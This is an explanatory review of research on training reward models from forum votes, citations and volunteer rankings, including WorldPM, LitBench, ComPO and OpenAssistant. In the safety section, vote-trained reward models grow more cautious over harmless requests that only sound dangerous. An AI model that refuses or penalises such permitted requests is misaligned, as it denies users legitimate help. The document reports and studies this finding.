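Forum users differ from the general public in age and sex. In Pew Research Center surveys, roughly a quarter of American adults use Reddit. Use is much higher among people under 30 than among those over 65, and higher among men than women. Stack Overflow, the programming site in the Stack Exchange network, skews further toward men, who made up more than nine in ten respondents to its 2022 survey of developers. Most of the OpenAssistant volunteers who answered that project's own survey were also men. The people who vote are a smaller group than the users or respondents these figures describe, and their ages and sexes are mostly unknown.

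An unbalanced membership distorts the labels only if the missing groups would have voted differently. Three projects that recruited people by background provide some evidence on whether those groups would have. All three paid their participants, so their data is not community feedback, but it can show what community feedback leaves out.

PRISM, which Kirk and colleagues published in 2024, recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries, including samples matched to the census in Britain and the United States. Participants described themselves in a survey, then held about 8,000 conversations with 21 language models and scored the replies. The team linked each score to a person, so it could rank the models again using only some of the participants, and the order changed depending on whom it included. A developer using one country's ratings could therefore choose a different model than a developer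 using the whole sample.

HUMAINE, a 2025 project by the research-recruitment company Prolific, drew on more than 23,000 people in Britain and the United States, balanced by age, ethnic group and politics. They compared 28 models in conversations of several turns. Age divided participants more than any other characteristic, and some models ranked quite differently among younger and older people. This is a problem for Reddit data, because Reddit's users also differ most visibly from the public in age. Despite these differences, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first overall with a probability of about 96 per cent. Participants declared a tie about 65 per cent of the time when asked about trust, ethics and safety, but only about 10 per cent when asked for an overall winner.

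Community Alignment, a 2025 dataset from Zhang and colleagues at Meta and elsewhere, addresses a different problem, the narrow range of answers that raters can choose from. The researchers surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found that their preferences varied much more than the answers of 21 leading models did. If every answer leans the same way, raters who want something else can't say so, however many comparisons they make. The team therefore generated sets of answers designed to differ from one another. Vote archives may have an advantage because many people with different views write the replies, although a forum's own consensus can narrow the range again.

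Collecting more votes doesn't make up for underrepresented groups. Suppose 70 per cent of people under 30 prefer answer A to answer B, but 40 per cent of older people do. If people under 30 are a fifth of the population, 46 per cent of the public prefers A, so B should win. If they cast three-fifths of the votes on a forum, A wins there with 58 per cent. A thousand more votes from the same forum would make the 58 per cent figure more precise but wouldn't bring it closer to 46 per cent.

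The standard correction weights each group by its share of the population. HUMAINE could do this because it had its participants' ages. A developer with a vote archive has only each reply's total, and can't tell a reply that everyone mildly liked from one that split the forum by age.

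## Training experiments with reward models built from forum votes

A reward model that predicts votes well may still rate a chatbot's answers inaccurately. Researchers have to test this outside the forum, either by comparing the model's scores with other people's judgements or by using the scores to train a policy. They did both before 2025, but mostly on a small scale or with votes as one of several data sources. WorldPM, the Qwen team's project with 15 million pairs from Stack Exchange, has since produced much more detailed results.

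### Early experiments

In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic added a training stage to get more out of small sets of expensive labels. In this stage, called preference model pre-training ("preference model" is another name for a reward model), a language model learned from millions of public comparisons. The team then fine-tuned it on a small labelled set. The comparisons included 5.8 million pairs from Stack Exchange, 1.1 million from Reddit and 1.4 million from Wikipedia. For the Wikipedia pairs, the team compared sections before and after an editor reverted suspected vandalism, and counted the restored text as better.

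The extra stage made models of more than about a billion parameters clearly more accurate when they were fine-tuned on 500 labelled pairs, and helped less with 5,000. But these results are averages over seven fine-tuning datasets, and only one, OpenAI's summary comparisons, contained workers' preferences between two responses. The others tested common sense and moral judgement.

Askell and colleagues got better results by training the model on "good" and "bad" labels than by training it on the forum's exact ranking of replies. When the forum ranked reply A above reply B, they taught the model that "good" suits A better than "bad" does, and that "bad" suits B better than "good" does. After fine-tuning on 500 pairs, this model was about 5 points more accurate than one trained on the ranking. They suggest that a model trained on the ranking has to unlearn parts of it when the fine-tuning data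 ranks things differently.

Training on comparisons alone also transferred poorly. It helped when there were very few labelled pairs, but with more of them the model did worse than one that had skipped this stage. The team solved this by also training the model to imitate the better text in each pair. They guessed that a model trained only on comparisons learns shortcuts, such as favouring text of a certain length or with certain common words.

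Meta used forum votes to get started on Llama 2 while it was still collecting its own paid comparisons. *Llama 2* (2023) reports 2.9 million comparisons for reward modelling, including 1.42 million from Meta's annotators, 1.04 million from Stack Exchange and 75,000 from SHP. The forum pairs counted for less in training than these totals suggest, because the final helpfulness model used all of Meta's own helpfulness comparisons but only a sample of the public data. Meta kept the public data because it did no visible harm and might make the reward model harder to exploit. This is evidence that votes can be used alongside paid labels, but it doesn't show how many paid labels they saved.

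Meta also tested SteamSHP-XL, one of the Stanford team's reward models. It agreed with the votes in SHP 75.7 per cent of the time, but with Meta's own helpfulness labels only 52.8 per cent of the time, barely above the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Those labels were hard for any model to predict. GPT-4 agreed with them 58.6 per cent of the time, and Meta's own helpfulness model 63.2 per cent.

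On Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons, SteamSHP-XL picked the response that labellers preferred only 34.2 per cent of the time, probably because it was trained only to judge helpfulness. A model trained this way will tend to score an answer to a dangerous question above a refusal.

In *Reinforcement learning for question answering in programming domain using public community scoring*, Gorbatovski and Kovalchuk (2024) trained a policy using reward models built from community votes, without paid labels. They used a very small language model, GPT Neo with 125 million parameters, and about 7,000 Stack Overflow entries on Python, excluding any that contained code, links or images. One reward model learned to predict an answer's score, which the researchers calculated by dividing its votes by the number of answers to the question and rescaling the result. Another reward model learned from pairs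 of answers.

Many questions had only one usable answer, so the researchers generated 6,872 more answers with their own model. For the score-predicting reward model, they scored these answers at around −0.5 because most of those they had looked at were wrong or uninformative. Much of the training signal therefore came from the researchers' assumption about machine-written answers rather than from votes.

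The reward model trained on pairs was right 95 per cent of the time on held-out data, but the policy trained on it produced repeated words and incoherent sentences. The score-predicting model was slightly less accurate, at 93 per cent on its own measure, but training with it was stable. The policy still improved very little. Its similarity to the forum's answers, measured by BertScore, a standard metric, rose from 0.9483 to 0.9493. Its average reward also rose, but training was designed to raise it.

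The researchers also marked answers to 100 questions as useful or not, and tested how well six automatic measures put useful answers near the top of a list of ten. On five of the six, the result was lower after reinforcement learning than before it. Most of the measured improvement came earlier, when the model learned to imitate the forum's answers. The study tested votes in a specialist field where no paid labels were available.

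### Three forums compared

To choose a forum for the WorldPM project, Wang and colleagues first trained copies of Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters, each on 800,000 pairs from Stack Exchange, Reddit or Quora, a general question-and-answer site. They then tested these reward models on comparisons between responses written mostly by machines. The figures are the percentage of pairs in which the reward model gave the better response the higher score.

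| Test | Stack Exchange | Reddit | Quora | ArmoRM (for reference) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena votes | 62.8 | 55.1 | 60.2 | 60.2 |
| Checkable answers | 62.1 | 59.4 | 57.7 | 64.3 |
| RMB | 76.7 | 59.5 | 66.1 | 72.3 |
| RewardBench | 84.4 | 77.0 | 69.0 | 89.8 |
| RM-Bench | 72.5 | 60.7 | 60.9 | 75.4 |

In the first row, the better response is the one a Chatbot Arena visitor chose. In the second, it is the one that correctly answers a question in mathematics, coding or another subject where answers can be checked. RMB relies mainly on GPT-4's judgements, with some human checking. RewardBench and RM-Bench each combine several kinds of test, including chat, reasoning and safety.

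The reward model trained on Stack Exchange votes scored well above those trained on other forums on every test. It also beat ArmoRM, a widely used open reward model, on Chatbot Arena votes and RMB, but lost to it on the rest. ArmoRM's training data includes ratings by AI systems, so it isn't a pure paid-label baseline. It also started from a different language model, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters.

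A later part of the same project allows a fairer comparison. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on HelpSteer2, a set of about 7,000 comparisons by trained annotators following guidelines. With no forum data, this model averaged 81.1 across the four parts of RewardBench, while the Stack Exchange model averaged 84.4. The HelpSteer2 model scored 62.1 on Chatbot Arena votes and 62.8 on checkable answers, and the Stack Exchange model scored 62.8 and 62.1. This comparison holds only if the team tested the forum-trained models without the correction for style described below. On this evidence, 800,000 pairs of forum votes trained the model about as well as 7,000 paid comparisons, or slightly better.

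That is over a hundred vote pairs for each paid one, and the result applies to only one small paid dataset. It also depends heavily on how the developer trains the model. *HelpSteer2* (2024), which introduced the paid dataset, reports a RewardBench score of 92.0 for a reward model trained on about 10,000 pairs. The choice of base model and training method can evidently matter more than the difference Wang and colleagues found between votes and paid labels.

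Wang and colleagues attribute Stack Exchange's lead to its strict moderation. Their random pairs may also have put Reddit at a disadvantage by including replies that got more votes because they had been visible longer. A fair test of Reddit's voters would first apply Stanford's timestamp rule.

Wang and colleagues used an existing Qwen reward model to remove pairs where its ranking differed from the votes. This raised the RewardBench score of the model trained on Quora data from 69.0 to 85.4, but raised the Stack Exchange model's score only from 84.4 to 84.9. Quora's votes may contain more noise. But filtering also passes on the Qwen model's preferences, as Wang and colleagues argue, so some of the Quora improvement may come from that model rather than from Quora's voters.

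The subject matter of the training data made little difference. A model trained only on Stack Exchange's mathematics board scored 83.3 on RewardBench and 62.9 on Chatbot Arena votes, almost the same as one trained on the whole network. The team concluded that human preferences are much the same whatever the topic. The result may only show that people on one network, whose boards have similar rules and habits, reward similar qualities in an answer. Goyal and colleagues found clear differences between subreddits when they tried to predict which posts would do well in each.

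### What 15 million pairs taught

For the main experiment, Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on about 15 million Stack Exchange pairs, using each pair once. Throughout training, they measured the models' loss on sets of comparisons from other sources. The results depended on what the comparisons tested.

Models of every size got steadily better at detecting flawed answers as the training data grew. In the three test sets, the worse response looks good but contains an inserted factual error, goes off topic or leaves something out. The loss followed a power law, falling by about the same proportion with each doubling of the data. Accuracy reached roughly 90 per cent on two of the sets. Developers worry about such flaws because a policy can learn to produce them if the reward model doesn't detect them.

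On questions with checkable answers, the results depended heavily on the size of the model. The smallest model didn't improve on any of the six test sets. The 7-billion-parameter model improved slightly on one coding test and on following instructions, but became worse on harder tests, including one of graduate-level science questions. The largest improved on all six. One plausible explanation is that votes can teach a model to prefer correct answers only if it can already recognise them, so a model that can't follow a proof would learn little from votes on it.

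More training data did not improve agreement with subjective preferences at any model size. The team tested the models against choices by Chatbot Arena visitors, the HelpSteer2 annotators and GPT-4. In each case the loss soon levelled off or began to rise, and the 72-billion-parameter model did no better than the 7-billion one. This is evidence against the idea that forum votes capture what people like in general. The Chatbot Arena labels are also unpaid votes, yet millions of extra votes from one site did not help the models predict the votes on another.

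Noise in the labels can't be the whole explanation, though it may be part of it. A 72-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on a large set of other labels, with no forum data, matched 68.1 per cent of the Chatbot Arena choices. Training on Stack Exchange had therefore left out something that a model could learn about those voters.

The more recent *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) uses a simpler setting. It describes training reward models of up to 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 comparisons, all labelled by one large reward model. A formula based on the square root of a logarithm fitted the results well across model sizes, levels of label noise and optimisation methods. But the same large reward model was also used to judge the outcome, so the training labels and the test had the same standard for a good answer. In WorldPM's subjective tests, the test's standard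 could differ from the one behind the training labels.

In the WorldPM run, the largest model's training loss dropped suddenly after about 12.6 million pairs, just as its gradients (which determine how training adjusts the model) briefly became much larger. Wang and colleagues call this a "moment of epiphany" and suggest that the model had found a more general way to represent preferences. They could be right, but the drop may have other causes, and a single episode isn't enough to tell which explanation is correct.

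### Length and formatting

Wang and colleagues think that the subjective tests went badly partly because the judges like long, heavily formatted answers, while WorldPM gradually learns to give less weight to length and formatting. Results from its early training support the claim about WorldPM. On held-out Stack Exchange pairs, the model soon reached 82 per cent accuracy where the longer answer had won, but only 57 per cent where the shorter one had. Most of the later improvement came from the pairs with shorter winners. Voters did favour longer answers overall, but the model's predictions followed length more closely than the votes did, and this gap shrank with more data and larger models.

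To test the first half, the team added a correction for style:

corrected difference = α × (difference in reward scores) + β × (difference in style)

Style here means an answer's length and its numbers of lists, headings and bold passages, and β contains a weight for each of the four. For each feature, the team divided the difference between the two answers by their total, so answers of 300 and 100 tokens (word fragments) would differ by 200/400, or 0.5, before a final rescaling. It then chose the α and β that best fitted the labels in each test set. If a set's judges prefer long answers, β accounts for that, and the reward model no longer loses marks for not sharing the preference.

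Correcting for style greatly changed the results for Chatbot Arena visitors and GPT-4, and the effect grew with training and model size. It changed the results for the HelpSteer2 annotators very little. After the correction, the 72-billion-parameter model outperformed the 7-billion one, except on GPT-4's judgements, where it remained slightly behind. Style therefore explains much of why the larger model had seemed no better.

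Style alone doesn't explain why more data failed to help. If style were the only conflict, the corrected loss should have fallen as training continued, but it did not. The models also stopped improving on HelpSteer2, where style had little effect on the labels. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the question is open and suspect other, unmeasured differences in taste, such as emotional or cultural ones.

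The conflict also appeared when the researchers used WorldPM to choose answers. A Qwen chat model wrote 256 answers to each prompt, WorldPM picked the one it scored highest, and an AI judge compared that answer with a rival. On Arena Hard, where the judge is instructed to value conciseness, results kept improving until about 10 million training pairs. On AlpacaEval, where the judge is instructed only to choose the best output from a human perspective, the 72-billion-parameter model did best after just 600,000 pairs. WorldPM picked shorter answers on both benchmarks as its training went on, and whether that change counted as progress or decline depended on the judge's instructions.

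The voters were sometimes wrong. In one Chatbot Arena comparison, a user asked whether a + c always divides b + d when a divides b and c divides d, then chose an answer with a confident but false proof that it does. The rejected answer gave a correct counterexample, since 2 divides 4 and 3 divides 9, but 5 doesn't divide 13. WorldPM scored the false proof at −1.84 and the counterexample at 0.76, which amounts to a 93 per cent probability that people would prefer the counterexample. A test of human preference can therefore penalise a reward model for favouring the correct answer. The team picked this case to make its point, so we can't infer from it how often voters make such mistakes.

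### Adding other labels afterwards

Most developers would train a reward model on votes first and then fine-tune it on better labels, as Askell and colleagues did. Wang and colleagues tested this on three datasets. HelpSteer2 has about 7,000 pairs labelled by hired annotators. From UltraFeedback, the team took about 100,000 pairs labelled by GPT-4. RLHFlow has about 800,000 pairs. For each dataset, the team fine-tuned one model that had already trained on forum votes and one that had not. The table gives some results for the 72-billion-parameter models after the correction for style, with the score without forum votes first.

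| Test | HelpSteer2 | UltraFeedback | RLHFlow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena votes | 64.8 → 66.7 | 65.1 → 66.9 | 68.1 → 68.9 |
| Mathematics (MATH questions) | 69.9 → 77.2 | 72.8 → 78.2 | 79.4 → 83.0 |
| Code (RM-Bench) | 60.8 → 69.3 | 67.3 → 70.2 | 72.2 → 73.5 |
| Attractive but flawed answers (OffsetBias) | 83.1 → 89.8 | 87.3 → 88.1 | 87.9 → 87.5 |
| Harmlessness (RMB) | 69.4 → 70.3 | 69.6 → 68.4 | 60.5 → 60.0 |
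| Mean change over all 18 reward-model tests | +3.3 | +1.4 | +0.3 |

The means in the last row are simple averages of the published results. They fall quickly as the added dataset grows, and with RLHFlow seven of the 18 scores went down. Votes are therefore most useful to a developer with few other labels, which matches the pattern Askell and colleagues found at a much smaller scale. The datasets also differ in quality and in who or what labelled them, so the decline may not be due to size alone.

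These results give a rough idea of how many labels the votes could save. The HelpSteer2 model beat the UltraFeedback model on only five of the 18 tests without votes, but adding votes to the HelpSteer2 model alone raised that to 16. In this experiment, 7,000 paid comparisons and a great many free votes did better than 100,000 comparisons labelled by GPT-4. The RLHFlow model, trained without WorldPM, still beat the HelpSteer2 model with votes on 11 of the 18 tests.

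Part of the benefit came from correcting a bias in the paid labels. After fine-tuning on HelpSteer2 alone, the 7-billion-parameter model detected inserted factual errors only 51.9 per cent of the time. Training on forum votes first raised this to 65.1 per cent. After the correction for style, the figures were 78.3 and 82.2 per cent. The smaller gap suggests that forum training had made the model's scores less sensitive to length and formatting. The uncorrected improvement matters more in practice, because a policy learns from the reward model's raw scores.

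The Qwen team also used WorldPM in its own training pipeline. It trained two 72-billion-parameter reward models on in-house preference data, one starting from WorldPM, and used each to train a 32-billion-parameter policy. The reinforcement learning method, GRPO, generates several answers to a prompt and rewards each by how far its score is above or below the group's average. The policy trained with the WorldPM-based reward model did better on all eight benchmarks. On the team's in-house tests it gained 7.9 points in code, 5.0 in following instructions and 4.6 in creative writing, but only 1.1 in open question answering.

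This is the most direct evidence so far that forum votes can improve a large policy as well as a reward model's test scores. Both reward models learned from the in-house data, so the result only shows the effect of adding votes to other labels. The in-house tests follow the method of Arena Hard, whose AI judge favours the conciseness that WorldPM tends to reward, so a different judge might have found smaller gains.

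Wang and colleagues note that the value of their results is also limited because WorldPM stopped improving early on matters of taste and judgement. Developers need reward models most for these matters, now that they have other ways to check mathematics, code and some facts. The gain in creative writing suggests that training on votes may still help in matters of taste once the model has been fine-tuned on other labels for its new task.

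### Mixed results on safety

Training on forum votes had no consistent effect on safety. With HelpSteer2, the 72-billion-parameter model improved on three of four safety tests, by 0.9 to 1.6 points. With UltraFeedback and RLHFlow, most scores stayed about the same or fell slightly. The largest fall was only 1.3 points, but safety didn't improve the way mathematics and code did.

Results from the models trained only on votes point to a possible reason. Wang and colleagues report that these models became better at judging responses to harmful requests and then levelled off. On harmless requests that only sound dangerous, such as questions about weapons in a computer game, the loss began to rise late in training. The team interprets this as growing caution and suggests that the model may be treating apparently innocent information as something people could misuse.

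Nobody has tested that explanation, and it would be surprising for a model to learn this from a site where people mostly try to answer the question. A vote archive probably contains few dangerous requests and even fewer polite refusals, so a model trained on it would learn little about when to refuse. SteamSHP-XL's preference for the wrong responses in Meta's safety tests is consistent with such a gap, although that model also learned from paid helpfulness labels. For now, a developer who starts from forum votes would need separate labels for safety.

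## Training experiments where the community's verdict is the goal

WorldPM and SteamSHP used votes as a cheap but unreliable proxy for whether an answer was helpful or correct. Other researchers try to predict the community's verdict itself, such as what the readers of a fiction forum or the scientists in a field will favour. The choice affects which labels count as mistakes. In the Reddit thread about shower water, the reply that sent the asker to Google outscored the one that gave an explanation. That label is probably wrong for a developer who wants helpful answers, but it is right for one who wants to predict what the forum likes.

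When the goal is to predict a community's verdict, held-out votes from the same community are a fair test. Herding and exposure bias remain problems because a score can still misstate what members think. A model that does well on this test has learned to predict popularity, but we need separate evidence that it can also recognise or produce good work.

### Citations as a reward

Tong and colleagues, who built the 720,341 pairs of papers matched by field and date, define scientific taste as the ability to judge and propose ideas with the potential for long-term impact. They measure impact by citations. Their judging model, Scientific Judge, reads the titles, abstracts and dates of two papers, reasons in writing, and predicts which has more citations. They trained it with GRPO, the method the Qwen team used with WorldPM. The model writes eight answers for each pair, and each answer gets a reward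 of 1 if it names the more-cited paper and 0 otherwise.

In testing, the team showed each pair in both orders and counted an answer as correct only if the model was right both times. Random guessing would therefore score 25 per cent, and always choosing the paper shown first would score zero. One of the smallest models, with 1.5 billion parameters, rose from 5.3 to 61.9 per cent, but some of that gain must come from the model no longer contradicting itself when the order changed. The judge that did best on the main test, a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters, started from a much higher score.

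| What the 30-billion-parameter judge had to predict | Pairs | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations, main test | 1,000 | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| Citations of papers from 2025 | 904 | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| Peer-review scores | 611 | 76.8% | 88.5% |
| Online attention | 599 | 78.1% | 86.3% |
| Citations of biology preprints | 160 | 65.0% | 70.6% |

OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 81.6 per cent on the main test without this training. The judge's lead of 11 pairs in 1,000 could easily be chance, and GPT-5.4 was ahead in computer science, by 87.5 to 83.5 per cent. It is fairer to say that the judge, a modest open model, matched a leading commercial one. The test pairs were also more clear-cut than the training pairs. The winner had to lead by at least 32 citations and half its own total, compared with 8 citations and 30 per cent in training.

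A model might do well on older papers because its training data included discussion of the famous ones. The papers from 2025 help to rule this out, especially the 194 pairs from September to December, which appeared after the base model's release. The judge improved from 69.6 to 81.4 per cent on those pairs. But the team took its citation counts in July 2026, when the 2025 papers were about seven to nineteen months old, so this test measures early reception, which may be a poor guide to long-term impact.

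Reputation and fashion don't seem to explain the gains either. Tong and colleagues tested the 30-billion-parameter judge and a 4-billion one on the 541 pairs linked to the same computer scientist, and on 245 pairs with closely similar topics. Training raised accuracy by 8.3 to 11.8 points in these tests. The judge could still have learned which kinds of paper attract citations within a topic. In one example it correctly chose a paper on an optimisation algorithm over one on synthetic training data. Its stated reason, that such algorithms stay useful while data pipelines change often, is a sensible forecast but has no bearing on whether either paper is sound.

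The peer-review test comes closest to measuring quality, since reviewers at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, are supposed to assess the work itself. But the test was easy, because the team kept only papers that were in the top or bottom tenth of their year's ratings and whose reviewers were relatively confident and agreed with one another. The median gap between the two papers in a pair was 6.1 points on a ten-point scale. The judge also got better at predicting Altmetric scores, which count mentions in news, social media and similar places. Tong and colleagues describe these scores as a measure of attention rather than quality. The judge could have made both gains by learning features that good papers and popular papers share.

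### Training a model to propose ideas

Tong and colleagues then used the 4-billion-parameter judge as a reward model to train a policy they call Scientific Thinker. The policy reads the title and abstract of a highly cited paper and writes a title and abstract for a follow-up study. It writes eight such proposals for each paper, and the judge compares every pair, for a total of 28 comparisons. A proposal's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins, so one that beats five of the other seven gets about 0.71. The team trained the policy on 4,000 papers from the first seven months of 2025.

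After training, the 30-billion-parameter policy's ideas beat those of its starting model for 81.5 per cent of 200 test papers. Most of that improvement did not depend on citations. When the team repeated the training with the same judge model before it was trained on any citation pairs, the policy still won 73.0 per cent of the time. An unimproved policy would win about half the time, so the untrained judge accounts for 23 points of the gain and the citation data for another 8.5. On papers from later in 2025, the figures were 83.0 and 70.5 per cent, so the citation data added 12.5 points. A gap of 8.5 points on 200 papers is only about twice its standard error, but the judge trained on citations produced the better policy in both tests.

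Three other language models (GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro) decided these contests by majority vote. They answered the same question as the judge had during training: which of two papers would have more citations if both came out at the same time. The win rates therefore show that the policy learned to write proposals that language models predict will be cited. Tong and colleagues defend the panel by noting that it picked the more-cited paper in 84.4 per cent of their benchmark's pairs. But those were real papers, with abstracts reporting completed work. An abstract for an imaginary study can describe any result, and a policy trained to win may learn to describe very impressive ones. Nobody carried out any of the ideas, as the team acknowledges, so the experiment can't show whether they were better science.

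### Votes on short stories

Readers' approval is a more natural goal for fiction, because a story has no correct answer that voters could get wrong. For *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025) built 43,827 training pairs and 2,480 test pairs of stories from r/WritingPrompts, a subreddit where people write stories in response to a prompt. They required each story to have at least 10 upvotes and the winner to have a clear lead, and they applied Stanford's timestamp rule. The longer story still won in 65 per cent of pairs, so they removed pairs until longer and shorter stories won equally often.

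Their experiments support filtering the data this carefully. A small reward model trained on pairs chosen without the timestamp rule levelled off at about 65 per cent accuracy on the test set. One trained on 1.03 million pairs chosen with the rule, but without controlling for length, reached about 70 per cent and mostly preferred the longer story. Both did worse than the same model trained on the far smaller filtered set. The comparison somewhat favours the filtered data, because the test pairs had passed through the same filters.

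The best reward model, with 8 billion parameters, agreed with the votes 78 per cent of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best general-purpose model tested in 2025, reached 73 per cent without training on the votes. Teaching a reward model to explain its choice before making it lowered its accuracy to 72 per cent.

Fein and colleagues also tested whether the reward model's scores predicted readers' preferences beyond Reddit. They had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, then showed the highest- and lowest-scoring stories to 46 crowdworkers in Britain and the United States. The crowdworkers chose the higher-scoring story 57 per cent of the time and the lower-scoring one 41 per cent. This is some evidence that the forum's votes reflect qualities other readers enjoy, though the effect is modest for a comparison between the top and bottom of 64 stories. The team didn't train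 a model to maximise the reward, so we don't know whether such training would keep improving the stories or fill them with the twists and punchlines the team noticed in many winning entries.

### Telling the model which community it is serving

A single reward model for many forums has to average their tastes. Kumar, Park and colleagues (2024) tried to avoid this in *COMPO* by putting the subreddit's name in front of every prompt. They collected 1.37 million training pairs from 187 subreddits on science, finance, history, politics, and gender and sexuality, choosing groups such as r/Conservative and r/askliberal that discuss similar subjects but have different values.

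They trained Llama 2, with 7 billion parameters, by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. DPO takes this quantity as a response's score and puts it into the Bradley-Terry formula:

score = β × log(policy's probability of the response / starting model's probability of it)

In ComPO, both probabilities depend on the subreddit's name as well as the question, so the same answer can score high for one subreddit and low for another.

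GPT-4 chose which of two answers would get more upvotes in the relevant subreddit. ComPO beat a model trained by DPO without subreddit names in 55 per cent of comparisons on gender and sexuality, 60 per cent on politics and 62 per cent on history. When the researchers gave ComPO the name of a random subreddit from the same group, its answers beat those written with the right name only 41 per cent of the time on politics and 48 per cent on finance. The model was therefore using the name, though the effect was small on some subjects. One reason may be that the question often reveals the subreddit, as ComPO's advantage was smaller where a classifier could guess the subreddit from the question alone.

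Human judges gave a similar result. Asked to predict upvotes rather than say which answer was better, they chose ComPO's answers 46.5 per cent of the time and the baseline's 37.1 per cent, and called the rest ties. On r/Conservative the gap was much wider, at 50.6 to 27.6 per cent. The researchers couldn't recruit enough members of each forum, so they looked for similar people. For r/AskWomen, for example, they looked for women who used Reddit. When answers are judged by predicted upvotes, one that flatters a forum's political beliefs succeeds whether or not it is accurate, and Kumar and colleagues warn that such models could reinforce echo chambers.

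### Learning the norms of particular communities

Two benchmarks from 2026 test whether language models can already identify what different communities value. *VASTU* (Goyal, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) uses 75,000 comments from 15 subreddits, half from the top 5 per cent by score and half from the bottom 70 per cent. Small text classifiers, trained separately for each subreddit, ranked a random high-scoring comment above a random low-scoring one 74 per cent of the time on average. Prompting a general-purpose model achieved 62 per cent at best, and with plain prompts these models missed over 80 per cent of the high-scoring comments. Ranking comments by how inoffensive they were did worse than chance, at 45 per cent.

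A single classifier trained on all 15 forums reached 73 per cent, one point below the separate classifiers. In the same group's study of posts from 100 subreddits, separate models had scored about eight points higher than a shared one. Most of what the *VASTU* classifiers learned may therefore be common across Reddit. Some of it may not concern values, because the labels come from raw scores. A good comment posted too late for people to read it counts as one the forum didn't value.

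*CommunityBench* (Lin and Wei, 2026) covers far more communities, 6,919, but has only one or two questions for most of them. Given a description of a subreddit and about four replies, the best of 17 models picked the highest-scoring reply 40 per cent of the time, compared with about 25 per cent for guessing. Accuracy was lower for subreddits with fewer subscribers. The models tested in both benchmarks date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

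Small forums also have fewer votes to train on. *Density-Guided Response Optimization* (Gerard and Volkova, 2026) proposes a method that needs no votes. It treats a reply as preferable if it resembles what people in the community usually write in similar situations. A text encoder turns posts and replies into points in space, with similar texts close together. For a new post, the method finds the 150 most similar earlier posts and scores each candidate reply by how densely the replies to those posts cluster around it. The higher-scoring of two candidates becomes the preferred reply in a pair for DPO.

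The researchers tested the method against the votes in SHP, which it had not been trained on. It picked the higher-scoring reply 57 per cent of the time on r/AskCulinary and 72 per cent on r/AskHistorians. SteamSHP, which was trained on those votes, did so 72 and 74 per cent of the time. The r/AskHistorians figure is based on only 164 test pairs, but it makes sense that the method did better there, because moderators enforce a strict standard and a typical reply is usually a good one.

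They then trained models for eating-disorder support groups on Reddit, Twitter and separate forums, and for Russian-language groups that document a conflict. Language models judged the results for relevance and authenticity, after a check against experts on 200 examples. They preferred the new method to ordinary imitation of the community's text in 54 to 58 per cent of comparisons. (These figures come from the results table. The accompanying text gives 58.8 per cent for the Reddit group, where the table has 53.8.)

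Authenticity is a risky goal for a support group. If members encourage one another to eat less, a reply that does the same would seem authentic, and a model that predicted the group's norms more accurately could do members more harm. Gerard and Volkova acknowledge that their method reproduces harmful norms by design and that acceptance is not endorsement. They recommend explicit human supervision for communities with such norms, which again requires people to judge replies by a standard other than what the community already accepts.

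## Case studies of volunteer rating projects

The organisers of a volunteer rating project can decide what to ask, show raters new machine-written outputs and check the work as it comes in, which a developer with a vote archive cannot do. But they have to give people a reason to work without pay. OpenAssistant, Pick-a-Pic and Chatbot Arena were all running by the spring of 2023, and each offered volunteers a different reason to take part.

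### OpenAssistant

OpenAssistant's volunteers did nearly every job that OpenAI had paid people to do for InstructGPT. Kilcher and colleagues split the work into small tasks on a website, so the project lost little when a volunteer left. One volunteer wrote an opening prompt, others replied as the assistant, and others continued the conversation as the user. A message could have several replies, so each conversation branched into a tree.

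Under the team's published settings, three volunteers reviewed each message. They flagged spam and rule-breaking, and could rate qualities such as humour and politeness on a five-point scale. Other volunteers ranked competing replies by preference. They were instructed in writing to put accuracy and helpfulness first, to ignore their own beliefs, and to rank a reply that admitted ignorance above one that was wrong. The volunteers therefore answered much the same question as paid labellers do.

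At least three people ranked each set of replies, and the team merged their rankings with a voting rule called Tideman's method. Suppose two volunteers rank three replies A, B, C and a third ranks them B, A, C. All three put A and B above C, so the method fixes those two results first. It then adds A's two-to-one win over B, which gives the order A, B, C. The method skips any weaker result that would contradict the order already fixed. When a developer splits the final order into preference pairs, A's narrow win over B counts as much as the unanimous wins over C.

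More than 13,500 volunteers completed over 625,000 tasks, but they favoured some kinds of work over others. Writing prompts was so popular that the team held a lottery to decide which ones to continue, and 52,159 of the 66,497 conversation trees contain only a prompt. The team counted only 10,968 trees as complete. A developer with paid labellers can assign them the less popular work.

OpenAssistant used points and leaderboards. Volunteers earned more points for writing a reply as the assistant than for writing a prompt, but they received many of those points only if other volunteers ranked the reply highly. A separate "Trollboard" listed the people whose messages drew the most complaints, to show the few volunteer moderators whose messages to check. The team also banned people it caught pasting in answers from ChatGPT. To check the moderation, Kilcher and colleagues ran an automatic toxicity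 detector over the messages. The average obscenity score was 2.0 per cent for deleted messages and 0.6 per cent for those that stayed. The moderators were evidently removing some offensive text, but the detector doesn't measure whether the remaining answers were accurate.

In the project's survey, 96 per cent of respondents were glad to have contributed and 62 per cent found the tasks enjoyable, though 41 per cent found them repetitive. About 89 per cent of respondents were men, and the median age was 26. Only 270 people answered, about 2 per cent of the volunteers. The team recruited them through the project's Discord chat server, so people who had become bored and left were unlikely to see the invitation.

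A small number of heavy contributors produced a large share of the data, and the team warns that these contributors' values and interests are probably over-represented. Merging three rankings protects against one eccentric volunteer, but it helps less if the same few people produced many of the rankings.

Models that learned to imitate the conversations generally improved, but reinforcement learning on the rankings had mixed results. A LLaMA model with 30 billion parameters scored 1068 on a chat rating after reinforcement learning, compared with 979 for a version trained only by imitation, but its score on a programming test fell from 0.20 to 0.15. Kilcher and colleagues suspect that their gains were less consistent than OpenAI's partly because the volunteers had ranked human-written replies rather than the model's own outputs, known as on-policy data.

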